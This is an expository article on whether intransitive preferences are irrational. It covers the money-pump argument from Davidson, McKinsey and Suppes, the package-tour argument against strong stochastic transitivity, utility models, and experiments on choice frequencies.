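# Are intransitive preferences irrational? The package-tour and money-pump arguments

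## Transitive preference and the first money-pump argument, 1926 to 1958

In decision theory, preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Most formal theories of rational choice assume transitivity. Expected utility theory requires it because the theory gives each uncertain prospect a score, the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether intransitive preferences, which violate this condition, are irrational.

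Two arguments dominate the discussion. According to the money-pump argument, which supports transitivity, an agent with circular preferences will pay for one exchange after another until it holds what it started with but has less money. The package-tour argument opposes a probabilistic condition that specifies how often a person who usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C. Whether the two arguments conflict depends on which condition each one concerns.

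### Preference, indifference and gaps

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses cups of coffee as an example, which can illustrate most of the terms here. A café sells coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). The basic relation is "at least as preferred as". A customer strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as preferred as B and B is not at least as preferred as A. She is indifferent between them if each is at least as preferred as the other. If neither is at least as preferred as the other, she has a preferential gap.

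Indifference and gaps both leave the customer with no preference either way, but a small improvement to one option distinguishes them. If she is indifferent between one lump and two, taking ten cents off the cup with two lumps is enough to make her prefer it. But if she cannot rank a pot of tea against a cup of coffee because she likes them for such different reasons, taking ten cents off either one still leaves her without a preference. Gustafsson builds this insensitivity to small improvements into his account of gaps, because without it the distinction between gaps and indifference would make no practical difference.

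Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A customer who cannot rank coffee against tea has incomplete preferences, though they can still be transitive. Full transitivity is a condition on the basic relation, "at least as preferred as": if it holds between x and y, and between y and z, it must also hold between x and z. This implies the familiar rule about strict preference. It also implies that an agent who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is indifferent between x and z.

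Suppose the customer cannot taste the difference that a single lump makes, but can taste the difference between one lump and three. She prefers less sugar for her health, unless she can taste the difference, in which case she prefers more because she likes sweetness. So she prefers one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one. Strict preferences that run in a circle like this are cyclic.

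If she stops caring about her health and cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she still prefers three to one. With only one strict preference, there is no cycle. Transitivity still fails, because one lump is at least as preferred as two, and two as three, but one is not at least as preferred as three. Transitivity also fails without a cycle if she prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, or has a preference gap between them. An argument that rules out cycles therefore does not establish transitivity. Ruling out the other patterns requires different money pumps, which philosophers have worked out since 2010.

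### From Ramsey's "book" to Mr. S.

The idea that incoherent attitudes expose a person to a sure loss is older than the money pump. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote *Truth and probability* in 1926, and it was published after his death (Ramsey, 1931). He proposed to measure a person's degrees of belief by the bets he would accept. He argued that consistent degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and that a cunning bettor could make a "book" against anyone who broke those laws. A book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person on its own, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and to degree 0.6 that it will not, will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. He will spend $1.20 and collect $1 whether or not it rains.

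Ramsey held that such beliefs violate the laws of preference between options, among which he included transitivity. A person who broke these laws would choose differently depending on how the options were presented, which Ramsey thought absurd. He made this remark in passing and did not construct a series of trades for someone with circular preferences.

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, the Stanford philosophers Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) wanted to state formal conditions for rational choice, much as logic states formal conditions for rational belief. Donald Davidson later became known for his work on language and action. J. C. C. McKinsey, a logician who had worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, died before the paper was finished. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, recounts that the project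 received money from the Ford Foundation and from two American military research offices interested in decisions under risk.

Their definition of a "rational preference ranking" has three axioms: strict preference is transitive, indifference is transitive, and for any two options x and y in the set, exactly one of three things holds: the agent prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent. The third axiom therefore includes completeness. To illustrate the definition, they listed the six strict rankings that the axioms allow for three forms of government (timocracy, oligarchy and democracy). A person can answer the three pairwise questions without ties in eight ways, and the two that the axioms exclude are the cycles, one in each direction.

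Davidson and colleagues knew that completeness might seem excessive, and asked whether it makes sense to say that the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They replied that the axiom covers only the options in a given set, so it can be read as limiting the set to comparable things. They imagined a man who prefers taking a wife to taking a mistress, and taking a mistress to buying a yacht, but who cannot compare the wife with the yacht. On their account, the three options do not belong in one ranking. This protects the axiom but leaves open what the man ought to do when all three are on offer.

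For the transitivity of strict preference they used a case about jobs. A cynical department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three:

| Job | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S. prefers A to B because the greater prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because a $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. He values each step up in rank at more than $500 when he considers it alone, but values the two steps together at less than $1,000. As with the lumps of sugar, small differences that he disregards one at a time add up to a difference that decides his choice.

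Davidson and colleagues conceded that Mr. S. may have good reasons for each comparison. Their first objection, which does not involve money, is that he cannot make a rational choice. They proposed that a rational choice is one where the agent prefers no other option to the one chosen. If Mr. S. takes A, he would rather have C; if he takes C, he would rather have B; and if he takes B, he would rather have A.

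Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that preferences between two options at a time need not settle what a person prefers when all three are available. Mr. S. might prefer C when the only alternative is A, but have no preference for C over A when B is also available. He could then choose A from the three without regret, even though his pairwise preferences remain cyclic. The objection has some force against the idea that a cycle makes choice impossible, but it doesn't help Mr. S. when somebody offers him the jobs two at a time, as happens next in the story.

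### The trades

In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues credit Norman Dalkey of RAND with the idea for the scene. In the scene, the department head has learned of Mr. S.'s preferences, and Mr. S. is in line for the assistant professorship, C.

The department head first notes that Mr. S. prefers B to C. He reasons that the difference must be worth something to Mr. S., so he offers him B, the associate professorship, for a small payment. Mr. S. agrees and pays $25 for B.

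Next the department head points out that Mr. S. prefers A to B and offers to arrange A, the full professorship, for a little more money. Mr. S. pays another $25, so he now has A and has paid $50 in total. He starts to leave, satisfied.

The department head then realizes that Mr. S. would rather have C than A, and calls him back to offer that change too. The 1955 text breaks off as he begins to state his condition. If the fee is again $25, Mr. S. pays it, because he does prefer C to A, and he is back in the assistant professorship he started with, $75 poorer. The same three trades can then be repeated, and ten rounds would cost him $750. Mr. S. still prefers B to C, and the fees he has already paid give him no reason to stop, because they are gone whichever job he takes.

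Gustafsson retells the story with a dean in place of the department head. The candidate starts with the full professorship, pays $20 for each of three swaps, and ends up with the same contract and $60 less. The argument does not depend on the starting point or the size of the fee.

Davidson and colleagues gave a similar argument for the axiom about indifference. A man might be indifferent between each option in a long row and the next, yet prefer the first to the last. Because he regards neighbours as equal in value, he will exchange the first for the second, the second for the third, and so on until he has the last option, which he considers worse than the first. They noted that he need not be able to see a difference between any two neighbours. If he holds that the two ends differ in value, he must only grant that there is a difference in value somewhere along the row.

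### What the argument assumes

Mr. S.'s loss follows only if certain assumptions hold, and most of the later literature consists of attempts to drop or defend one of them.

Every preference in the cycle has to be strict. If Mr. S. were indifferent between C and A, he would have no reason to pay for the last swap, and the department head could not complete the cycle at a profit.

He must also be willing to pay for each swap, which requires slightly more than preferring one job to another. For some small enough fee, he must still prefer B minus the fee to C. Gustafsson explicitly requires that a rational person who prefers x to y prefers it by some margin. Without this requirement, a person could keep his cyclic preferences and escape the pump by never wanting to pay for anything. Such margins are easy to imagine for Mr. S. If the fee is counted against the first year's salary, he needs to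 value each single step in rank at more than $525 and the two steps together at less than $975.

Mr. S. considers each offer as if it were the last he will receive, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A candidate who knew the whole series of offers in advance could foresee the outcome and might turn one of them down. Defenders of the argument have been working on this difficulty since 1986.

The argument works only if Mr. S.'s preferences stay the same throughout. If he changes his mind about the full professorship between the second offer and the third, he has paid for three things that he wanted at the time, which is not irrational. Davidson and colleagues accepted this. They suggested treating preferences as dispositions that last over a period, for which single choices are only evidence, and said they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he turned out to have changed his mind.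 They also had a formal device for such cases. If a person values x differently at two times, x at each time can be treated as a separate option, and the apparent cycle disappears.

The device needs limits, because without them anybody could describe the assistant professorship before the trades and the same post after them as two different options, and no pattern of choice would ever count as intransitive. Levy and Gustafsson both make this point. Transitivity rules out a pattern of choice only if there are differences between options that a rational agent is not permitted to care about, and the money-pump argument relies on the assumption that the time of the offer is one of them.

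Finally, the argument assumes that a sure loss reveals irrationality, which can be understood in two quite different ways. One is that the loss is harmful, so cyclic preferences are bad for the people who have them because somebody may exploit them. That alone would be a rather weak argument. Few people ever meet a department head of this kind, and someone who did could decline to deal with him without changing their preferences.

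The other thought is that the loss is a sign of an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who took this view of Dutch books, as Ramsey's books came to be known. Lewis held that a person who is open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He thought this contradiction mattered, rather than the risk of loss, because there are few sneaky Dutchmen and one can refuse to do business with them. Ramsey had moved some way in this direction in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note. There he gave up his earlier essay's psychological reading of subjective probability and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

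One can say the same of Mr. S. He will pay $50 to get from C to A by way of B, and $25 to get from A straight back to C, so he puts a positive price on both an exchange and its reversal. Gustafsson's version of the argument fits this reading. He says it is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. In his view, a person's rationality cannot depend on which situations he happens to meet, so it is enough that in some possible situation his preferences would lead him to pay for what he could have kept for free.

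The inconsistency reading is the better one, but it has a weakness. Saying that Mr. S. would pay to go in both directions nearly restates that his preferences are cyclic. Someone who finds each of the three comparisons reasonable may reply that of course he would pay for each trade, and ask what is wrong with that. The trades add a result that is bad by Mr. S.'s own standards, because he ends up with the job he began with and less money, and he prefers more money to less. So the details of the trades matter even to people who don't care about exploitation.

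### Choice as a matter of frequency

Unlike Mr. S., real people often give different answers when asked to compare the same two jobs more than once. Davidson and colleagues saw that this made it hard to say when a person has a cycle, because the three choices take place at different moments and each may come from a momentary ranking that is transitive. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had already dealt with such variation in the 1920s. He had subjects compare pairs of stimuli, such as two lights, repeatedly, and ranked as brighter the light that a subject judged brighter more than half the time.

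The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee applied this method to choices about money in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). According to Moscati, ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen received a dollar at each session and played a version of poker dice. The experimenters showed a hand, such as 66431, and a prize. A subject could either decline or roll five dice, winning the prize if he beat the hand and losing five cents if he did not. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and the subjects knew the odds.

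Mosteller and Nogee offered each gamble more than once and found that acceptance rose gradually with the prize. A subject nearly always declined when the prize was low, sometimes accepted when it was intermediate, and nearly always accepted when it was high. If preferences were as definite as the theory implied, he would have refused every prize below a certain sum and accepted every prize above it. Mosteller and Nogee defined the point of indifference as the prize at which he accepted half the time.

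From these points they worked out what money was worth to each subject. They set the utility of no change at 0 and that of losing five cents at −1. If a subject has a chance q of winning and is indifferent between gambling and declining, then q × u(prize) − (1 − q) = 0, so the utility of the prize is (1 − q)/q. For a hand that he would beat about one time in three, the prize that he accepted half the time has a utility of 2. The method gave them a utility curve for every subject except one undergraduate, who behaved too erratically.

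Mosteller and Nogee used frequencies only to find the point of indifference, and the theory they tested still assumed definite preferences. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), Davidson and Jacob Marschak, an economist and early supporter of expected utility theory, put the frequencies into the theory itself. They first considered other ways of handling inconsistent choices. One is to call every deviation an error. Another is to count a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes as different options. A third is to treat each inconsistency as indifference, so that a person who picks a over b, b over c and c over a is indifferent among all three, but they thought this would make indifference turn up nearly everywhere.

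They themselves started from the choice probability p(x,y), which is how often an agent who has to pick either x or y picks x, so p(x,y) and p(y,x) add up to 1. They asked when such probabilities reflect a utility function u, in the sense that p(a,b) is at least as great as p(c,d) exactly when the difference u(a) − u(b) is at least as great as u(c) − u(d). If they do, the further apart two options are in value, the more reliably the agent picks the better one.

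The definition has a problem when a choice is certain. Everyone always takes six cents over five cents and $5,000 over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition makes the two differences in utility equal, which Davidson and Marschak called absurd. They had no full solution, so they assumed that no choice probability in their theory was ever 0 or 1.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

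Davidson and Marschak tested some of the theory's consequences for three options at a time, whereas a test of the whole theory would have compared differences between many pairs of options. Their tests required versions of transitivity that apply to probabilities. They took the terms "weak" and "strong" for these versions from Vail, who had proposed a stochastic model of utility in 1953. Later writers added a moderate version between them. All three conditions apply when p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2.

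Let p(x,y) be the probability that a person chooses x over y, and suppose that p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) then requires that p(x,z) is also at least 1/2. Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) requires that p(x,z) is at least the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z), and strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires that it is at least the larger.

Let the customer in the café choose one lump over two on 60 per cent of occasions, so that p(A,B) = 0.6, and two lumps over three on 70 per cent, so that p(B,C) = 0.7. The conditions set different minimums for how often she must choose one lump over three:

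| Condition | Rule applied to 0.6 and 0.7 | Minimum for p(A,C) |
|---|---|---|
| WST | one half | 0.5 |
| MST | the smaller number | 0.6 |
| SST | the larger number | 0.7 |

If she chooses one lump over three 55 per cent of the time, she satisfies only WST. At 65 per cent she also satisfies MST, and at 70 per cent or above she satisfies all the conditions. Below 50 per cent she satisfies none.

SST follows from the idea that each option has one fixed value. Suppose the customer chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. On Davidson and Marschak's definition, u(A) is then at least as great as u(B), so u(A) − u(C) is at least as great as u(B) − u(C), and therefore p(A,C) is at least as great as p(B,C). The same reasoning, applied to the choice of B over C, shows that p(A,C) is at least as great as p(A,B). So p(A,C) is at least as great as the larger of the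 two, as SST requires. Davidson and Marschak also showed that for a set of exactly three options, utilities that fit the choice probabilities exist whenever SST holds.

In a simple model with fixed values, A has 21 lottery tickets, B has 14 and C has 6, and the customer's choice between any two cups is a random draw from the tickets for those two. She chooses A over B with probability 21/35, or 0.6, and B over C with probability 14/20, or 0.7. She chooses A over C with probability 21/27, or about 0.78, which is above the 0.7 that SST requires.

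The same lottery shows why a single round of bad trades proves little about a person whose choices vary. A person who chose among Mr. S.'s jobs in this way would swap C for B with probability 0.7, B for A with probability 0.6 and A for C with probability 6/27. If we ignore the effect of the fees, he would make all three trades about nine times in a hundred. He would then have lost money by chance, without having a cycle in his values, whereas the money-pump argument is about agents whose preferences lead them to make all three trades.

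Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) is ordinary transitivity with "at least as preferred" replaced by "chosen at least half the time". Mr. S. always takes A over B, B over C and C over A, so p(A,B) = 1, p(B,C) = 1 and p(A,C) = 0, which is the largest possible violation of WST. The money pump is an argument against preferences like his, and so for ordinary transitivity.

The package-tour argument is an objection only to SST. It relies on a choice between a trip and the same trip with a trivial bonus. Everybody takes the bonus every time, and Davidson and Marschak had excluded such pairs from their theory. A person who rejects SST on these grounds need not have cyclic preferences. If p(A,B) = 0.6, p(B,C) = 0.7 and p(A,C) = 0.65, she violates SST but still favours A over B, B over C and A over C, so a department head could not use those preferences to lead her round in a circle. She can accept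 the whole case against Mr. S. and still think that SST is too strong a requirement.

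## The package-tour argument against strong stochastic transitivity, from about 1960

A customer at a travel agency is choosing between a package tour to Paris (P) and one to Rome (R). She finds the choice hard. If the agency offered her the two tours on many separate occasions, she would choose Paris about half the time, so p(P,R) = 1/2. The agency also sells P+, the same Paris tour with a small bonus, say one dollar off the price. She would always choose P+ over P, so p(P+,P) = 1.

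Since p(P+,P) = 1 and p(P,R) = 1/2 are both at least 1/2, strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires p(P+,R) to be at least the larger of the two, which is 1. So she must choose Paris with the bonus over Rome every time. The moderate condition (MST) requires p(P+,R) to be at least the smaller of the two, which is 1/2, and the weak condition (WST) also requires at least 1/2.

SST's conclusion seems wrong because a dollar discount doesn't change what made the choice hard, which was weighing museums against ruins and one cuisine against another. She would presumably keep hesitating, and perhaps choose Paris very slightly more often than before.

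A dollar off Rome doesn't settle her choice either, so a hidden preference for Rome can't explain why a dollar off Paris is too little to win her over. By the same derivation, SST requires her to choose Rome plus a bonus (R+) over plain Paris every time. A single dollar would therefore always send her to whichever city the agency discounted.

The argument also doesn't need an exact tie. If she picks Rome 52 per cent of the time, then p(R,P) = 0.52 and p(R+,R) = 1. SST again requires p(R+,P) = 1, so adding the dollar would have to raise her rate of choosing Rome from 52 to 100 per cent.

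The argument also works without choices made with certainty, which Davidson and Marschak excluded. Suppose the customer overlooks the discount one time in a hundred, so that p(P+,P) = 0.99. SST then requires her to choose P+ over Rome at least 99 per cent of the time, which is hardly more believable than 100 per cent.

The dispute is about what it means when someone chooses each of two options half the time. Mosteller and Nogee had used that frequency to locate the point of indifference, and if the customer is indifferent between Paris and Rome, a dollar in favor of one should be enough to make her choose it. But she might also choose each city half the time because she has a preferential gap between them, or because the value she places on each city varies from day to day. In either case, there is no reason to expect a dollar to settle her choice.

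### From bundles of goods to Paris and Rome

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) traces the argument to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who published it in 1958 as an example about bundles of goods. A consumer is equally likely to choose bundle A or bundle B, because comparing them involves several difficult trade-offs between their goods. Adding a little to A makes a bundle A′ that she will always choose over A. But it would be unreasonable to expect the small addition to resolve all the difficulty of comparing A′ with B.

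Georgescu-Roegen had been thinking about hesitation for two decades. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) describes a 1936 article in which Georgescu-Roegen used p(x,y) for the probability that a person presented with x and y several times would judge x the greater. He took the idea from psychologists' work on the smallest differences people can perceive. He thought the standard theory, which assumes definite preferences, held only in the limiting case of consumers who had a great deal of time to choose. Economists almost entirely ignored this part of the article before 1950.

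In 1965 Luce and Suppes credited the example to the statistician L. J. Savage. In his version, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for minor improvements such as a bell, and the child still hesitates. When an impatient parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately picks the one with the bell. According to He and Natenzon, the psychologist Amos Tversky recast the story in 1972 with a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome and a small sum of money.

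### Models with fixed values and models with varying values

Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, distinguish two main classes of theory that give exact choice probabilities. In a fixed utility model, each option has a constant value, and the person's choice is probabilistic. In a random utility model, the values vary between occasions, and the person always chooses the option with the highest value at that moment.

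A fixed utility model can be written p(x,y) = F[u(x), u(y)], where F rises with the value of x, falls with the value of y, and equals 1/2 when the two values are the same. Every such model implies SST, by the same reasoning as in Davidson and Marschak's theory. For the tours, it also implies the stronger result that p(P+,R) equals p(P+,P) exactly. Since p(P,R) = 1/2, Paris and Rome must have equal values, so u(R) can replace u(P) in the formula.

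The lottery tickets in the café example follow Luce's rule, a fixed utility model that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959: p(x,y) = v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)), where v is an option's number of tickets. If Paris and Rome have one ticket each and the customer takes P+ over P with probability 0.99, then P+ must have 99 tickets, because 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99. P+ therefore also beats Rome with probability 0.99. The rule cannot describe a bonus that is easy to notice but worth very little, so it makes Paris with a dollar off 99 times as valuable as Paris.

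A random utility model can describe such a bonus. Suppose that the difference between the value of Paris and the value of Rome varies from day to day along a normal curve with mean 0, and that the dollar is worth one hundredth of that curve's standard deviation. On any given day the customer adds the dollar to whatever Paris is worth to her that day, so she always takes P+ over P. She takes P+ over Rome whenever Rome's lead over Paris is smaller than the dollar, which happens with probability 0.504. On each day she has one of three rankings:

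| Ranking on the day | Probability |
|---|---|
| P+ over P over R | 0.500 |
| P+ over R over P | 0.004 |
| R over P+ over P | 0.496 |

Each of these rankings is transitive, but the frequencies still violate SST because 0.504 is far below the required 1. The dollar changes her choice only on the few days when she likes the two cities almost equally.

The result depends on P and P+ rising and falling together. Two popular random utility models, Case V of Thurstone's model and the multinomial logit (the most common), instead make the random part of each option's value independent of the others. Rieskamp and colleagues note that both imply SST. Independence leads to a different absurdity when applied to the tours. If P+ and P are independent, and the difference between them varies as much as the difference between Paris and Rome, the customer takes P+ over P with probability 0.504, so she turns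 down a free dollar almost half the time.

Tversky's own model, elimination by aspects, reaches the right answer in a different way. It treats each option as a set of features, or aspects, with different weights. The person picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Aspects that all the options share don't affect the choice. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* apply this to the tours, with a weight of 1,000 for what only Paris offers, 1,000 for what only Rome offers, and 1 for the dollar. P is chosen over R with probability 1,000/2,000, or one half. P+ is certain to be chosen over P, with probability 1/1, because they differ only by the dollar. P+ is chosen over R with probability 1,001/2,001, or about 0.5002.

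A person can have a transitive ranking on each occasion and still make choices that don't make sense as a whole. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time he gives an opinion to decide whether to speak as a committed republican or as a socialist. A random utility model fits him exactly, but few people would call him rational. They add that random utility models can violate even weak stochastic transitivity (WST). *Transitivity of preferences* draws the related conclusion that a violation of WST does not show that a person's preferences are intransitive.

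Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore propose a stricter test, which turns choice frequencies into definite preferences. They set a threshold between 0 and 1, and count an option as acceptable if the ratio of its choice frequency to that of the person's most-chosen option is at least the threshold. Then they check whether the acceptable options are the ones that someone with transitive, though possibly incomplete, preferences would pick. They call a person who passes at every threshold "maximally rational".

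The customer with the varying values passes. She chooses Rome over P+ 49.6 per cent of the time, which is about 98 per cent as often as she chooses P+ over Rome. At any threshold below that, both are acceptable, and her choices match those of someone who prefers P+ to P but ranks neither against Rome. At higher thresholds only P+ is acceptable, and her choices match those of someone who ranks P+ above both Rome and P and treats those two alike. Both patterns are transitive, so on this measure she can violate SST without any loss of rationality.

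### Ranking options by how they do against a third

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo gave a different account of what SST requires. Rieskamp and colleagues report that they proved in 1969 that SST is equivalent to an independence condition. For choices between pairs, the condition is that if x is at least as likely as y to be chosen over one alternative, then x is at least as likely as y to be chosen over every alternative. In symbols, if p(x,z) ≥ p(y,z), then p(x,w) ≥ p(y,w) for every w.

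Independence implies SST. Suppose that p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2, and treat a choice between two copies of the same option as an even chance, so that p(y,y) = p(z,z) = 1/2. Then p(x,y) ≥ p(y,y), so by independence p(x,z) ≥ p(y,z). Likewise, p(y,z) ≥ p(z,z), so p(y,x) ≥ p(z,x), which is equivalent to p(x,z) ≥ p(x,y). Therefore p(x,z) is at least as large as both p(x,y) and p(y,z), as SST requires.

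For the converse, suppose that SST holds and that p(x,y) is at least 1/2. Then x does at least as well as y against any z:

- If y wins at least half the time against z, SST gives the result directly.
- If x wins at least half the time against z and y does not, the result is immediate.
- If z wins more than half the time against both, then z usually beats x and x usually beats y. SST applied to z, x and y makes p(z,y) at least p(z,x), so x loses to z no more often than y does.

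So whichever of x and y is chosen more often over the other is also chosen at least as often over any third option. To handle ties, He and Natenzon's definition of SST also requires p(x,z) to be above both p(x,y) and p(y,z) whenever those two are above 1/2.

The package tours violate independence as clearly as they violate SST, because whether Paris does as well as Rome depends on which tour they are compared with. Travelers choosing between plain Paris and Rome pick Paris half the time, as often as they would pick a second copy of the Rome tour over the first. When the alternative is Paris with the bonus, they never pick plain Paris but still pick Rome about half the time.

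The economist Gérard Debreu attacked a related condition in 1960 with an example about larger menus. The marketing scholars Kohli and Jedidi state the example in general form, and recordings of music can illustrate it. Suppose a listener chooses a recording of a Beethoven symphony over a recording of a Debussy quartet 60 per cent of the time. The shop then adds a second, nearly identical recording of the same symphony. The listener is still essentially choosing between Beethoven and Debussy, so he should still choose Debussy 40 per cent of the time and each Beethoven recording 30 per cent of the time. He used to choose the first Beethoven recording more often than the Debussy and now chooses it less often, although neither recording has changed.

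Under Luce's rule, however, with three tickets for each Beethoven and two for Debussy, adding the near-copy cuts Debussy's share from 40 per cent (2/5) to 25 per cent (2/8). The near-copy takes customers from Debussy and the other Beethoven in the same proportion. Restricting the theory of fixed values to choices between two options would avoid Debreu's example, but not the package-tour case, in which the customer never sees more than two tours at a time.

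### Frequencies in experiments

People often hesitate in the way the argument assumes. Rieskamp and colleagues report that when participants choose twice between the same two gambles, which have about equal expected value but different risk, they change their choice in roughly 25 per cent of pairs. In a 2001 study, the economist John Hey gave 53 people the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions and paid them according to the outcomes. Between the first and second sessions they changed 11 per cent of their choices on average, and nobody repeated all hundred. Between the fourth and fifth they still changed 9 per cent. Hey did not let participants say they were indifferent, so some of the changes may have been between gambles they valued equally.

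Researchers first tested SST by counting how many sets of three options, or triples, violated it. In 1961 Coombs and Pruitt found violations in 25 per cent of triples, using money gambles that differed in how widely their outcomes varied. Griswold and Luce found violations in 26 per cent in 1962, using gambles for cigarettes. In 1971 Rumelhart and Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, and 46 per cent of triples violated SST.

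When a triple satisfies WST and its three choice frequencies all differ, the frequencies can fall in six orders, and SST holds only in the two where p(x,z) is the largest. If every order were equally likely, two-thirds of these triples would violate SST. The observed violation rates are well below that, so SST captures a real tendency for people to choose more consistently when options are further apart in value. Some of the violations may be accidents of sampling, since each frequency comes from a limited number of choices. The rates alone do not show that people violate SST for the reason the package-tour argument gives.

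Experiments that place two similar options beside a dissimilar one are better evidence. Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Of the three rectangles that He and Natenzon pick out, two had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each of them half the time. The third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time over the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over the other, although the difference in area was the same.

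Soltani, De Martino and Camerer tested a close analogue of the package-tour case in 2012. They recorded thousands of choices by 21 male students at the California Institute of Technology. For each student, they adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until he was about equally likely to choose either. They then introduced a lottery plainly better than the safer one. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95 per cent of the time, but over the risky lottery only 78 per cent of the time. When the new lottery was instead plainly worse than the safer one, students chose the safer lottery over it 96 per cent of the time, but the risky lottery over it only 67 per cent.

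Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, show the same pattern. In 2015, Lea and Ryan played them pairs of calls that differed in attractiveness and speed. The frogs chose call B over call A in 63 per cent of trials, A over C in 84 per cent, and B over C in 69 per cent. SST would require them to choose B over C in at least 84 per cent.

In 1992, Mellers and colleagues studied three gambles with nearly identical expected values. Gamble A offered a 29 per cent chance of $3, gamble B a 5 per cent chance of $17.50, and gamble C a 9 per cent chance of $9.70. Participants rated how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other. Their ratings were later converted into proportions, which are therefore not direct counts of choices. The proportions were 0.59 for A over B, 0.72 for B over C and 0.51 for A over C. The same pattern appeared whether or not participants were paid what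 the gambles yielded.

| Options x, y, z | p(x,y) | p(y,z) | p(x,z) | SST minimum | MST minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle, similar shape, different shape | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Improved safer lottery, safer lottery, risky lottery | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Risky lottery, safer lottery, worsened safer lottery | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Frog calls B, A, C | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
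| Gambles A, B, C | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Every row violates SST. All except the last satisfy MST.

### Similarity and moderate utility

Mellers and Biagini (1994), as summarised by Rieskamp and colleagues, explained such results by similarity. When two options are alike in one respect, people pay more attention to how they differ in others. Someone comparing two jobs with nearly the same salary gives more weight to the difference in commuting time. Gambles B and C offer similar chances of winning, 5 and 9 per cent, so the difference between $17.50 and $9.70 stands out and B looks much better. Gamble A differs from C in both chance and prize, and neither difference stands out. P+ and P differ only by the dollar, so people attend only to that.

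The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, adds this idea to fixed values. Each option has a value u, and each pair has a distance d(x,y), which measures how different the two options are. The choice probability is

p(x,y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / d(x,y)),

where F is an increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that equal values give 1/2. For a given difference in value, the more the options differ in other respects, the closer the choice comes to an even chance.

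The distances must behave like distances on a map, so that the direct route from x to z is never longer than the route through y. This requirement produces MST. Suppose that u(x) is at least u(y), and u(y) is at least u(z). The gap in value between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z, while the distance between x and z is at most the sum of the two corresponding distances. So the ratio for x and z is at least the sum of the two gaps divided by the sum of the two distances. This fraction lies between the ratio for x and y and the ratio for y and z, or equals both if they are the same. The ratio for x and z is therefore at least the smaller of those two ratios, so p(x,z) is at least the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z).

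He and Natenzon proved the converse, that if the choice probabilities for a finite set of options satisfy MST, then some values and distances reproduce them. Their MST is slightly stricter than the usual one, because it requires p(x,z) to be above the smaller of the two probabilities unless all three are equal. For the tours, this means that the customer must choose P+ over Rome more than half the time, by any margin. No finite number of observations could distinguish the two versions.

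One special case is the nested logit, which groups similar options and assigns a short distance within each group. In this example, P and P+ form a Paris group and are 0.002 apart, while each is at a distance of 1 from Rome. The dollar adds 0.01 to the value of Paris, so P+ exceeds both P and R in value by 0.01. The ratio for P+ and P is 0.01/0.002 = 5, which gives P+ a probability of about 0.993. The ratio for P+ and R is 0.01/1 = 0.01, which gives P+ a probability of only about 0.5025.

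WST is too weak a replacement for SST. If a person chooses x over y and y over z each 95 per cent of the time, WST allows her to choose x over z just 51 per cent of the time, while MST requires at least 95 per cent. He and Natenzon compared the two conditions by counting how many orderings of the choice probabilities each permits. With three options, MST permits four of the six orderings that WST permits. The share falls to less than a quarter with four options and less than one in seventeen with five.

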